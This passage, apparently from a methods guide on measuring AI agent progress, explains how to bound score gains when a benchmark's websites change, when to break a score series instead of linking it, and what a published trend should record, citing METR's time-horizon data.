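### Bounds when agents may be affected differently

A bootstrap accounts for chance variation but not for a wrong assumption. If site changes may have affected old and new agents differently, testers can make a weaker assumption and report the range of answers it allows.

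In the January and July example, the new agent's January score could logically have been anything from 0% to 100%, so its gain over the old agent's 40% could be anywhere from −40 to 60 points. To narrow this range, the team might assume that the changes lowered the new agent's score by between 0 and 24 points, which is twice the old agent's 12-point drop. The new agent's January score would then be between 55% and 79%, and its gain between 15 and 39 points.

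These limits also contain sampling error. With 100 tasks run once each and the runs treated as independent, the standard error is 7 points at the lower limit and 11 at the upper one. Adding 95% margins widens the range to between about 1 and 61 points. The team could still conclude that the new agent was better on January's site, but it couldn't say with any precision how much better.

The "twice" in this assumption needs a justification. A panel can provide one. In the earlier example, the four reference agents implied a January score between 91% and 96% for the new agent. But a new agent may fall outside the panel's range. On *TimeWarp*'s rebuilt sites, training a model on the oldest design more than quadrupled its loss on the most modern one.

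Testers can also calculate how wrong the assumption would have to be to overturn their conclusion, so that readers can judge whether an error that large is plausible. The new agent's lead on January's site disappears only if it would have scored 40% or less there. In that case, the changes that lowered the old agent's score by 12 points would have raised the new agent's score by at least 15.

### When to declare a break in the series

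Testers have to end the old series of scores and start a new one, instead of linking them, if the two benchmark versions share no tasks or agents and nothing else connects them. They should also start a new series if the new version measures a different skill, even if scores on the two versions are highly correlated.

A link can also fail because the new agents are much stronger than the anchors. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Linking a horizon that long to an older one would give a number that looks precise but depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve.

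In other cases, the decision depends on how much uncertainty is acceptable in the trend. The range of 15 to 39 points shows that agents improved but not that progress sped up. Testers should show a break if the range is wider than the change they want to measure. They should also consider one if the link changes substantially when they leave out a single website or reference agent.

Vařejková and colleagues use a standard from educational testing, under which a difference between two linking methods matters if it exceeds half a reported score point. On a benchmark reported in whole percentage points, the limit would be 0.5 points. The two estimates in the January and July example, 67.0% and 67.7%, differ by more than that. An agent benchmark will usually need a looser limit, but its developers should choose it before they see the new scores. Otherwise they may be tempted to declare a break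 whenever a link makes their agent look worse.

A non-significant test result is not enough to justify a link. If the true slope of the logit link between MMLU and MMLU-Pro were 0.976, as observed, Costa's test would have had only a 6% chance of detecting that it differed from 1. Testers should check whether the confidence interval rules out a difference large enough to matter.

After a break, a chart should show two lines with a gap between them. Agents that ran on both versions should appear on both lines, so readers can see how the change affected their scores.

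### What a published trend should record

Costa lists six things that a dated forecast should report, including the exact agent set-up, the method of linking and the dependence between sources. A trend from a live benchmark also needs a record of the environment. Together, these suggest the following:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Whether the trend shows the current-environment gain, the original-environment gain or something else, and on what kind of task |
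| Agent | Model version, scaffold version, settings, tools and computing budget |
| Environment | Version or date, location of the tests, and any saved pages or copies |
| Tasks | Version of the list, with the date and reason for every addition, edit and removal |
| Judge | Model or program version, instructions, grading date and agreement with human graders |
| Runs | Date and result of every attempt, including outages, blocked runs and retries |
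| Anchors | Shared tasks and agents, and the rule for excluding any of them |
| Link | Formula, scale and standard error, with the result on at least one other reasonable scale |
| Uncertainty | The units that the testers resampled, and the assumptions behind any bounds |
| Missing results | Agents that the testers could not run or chose not to run, and why |
| Sources | Which results share a team, tasks or a method |
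| Revisions | A dated list of corrections and breaks, with the old series still available |
| Forecast | A copy saved before the new results arrived, and the rule for scoring it |

Results of individual attempts are especially useful because other researchers can use them to try a different correction. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, keeps version 1.0 of its time horizons on the same page as version 1.1, and lists its corrections by date.
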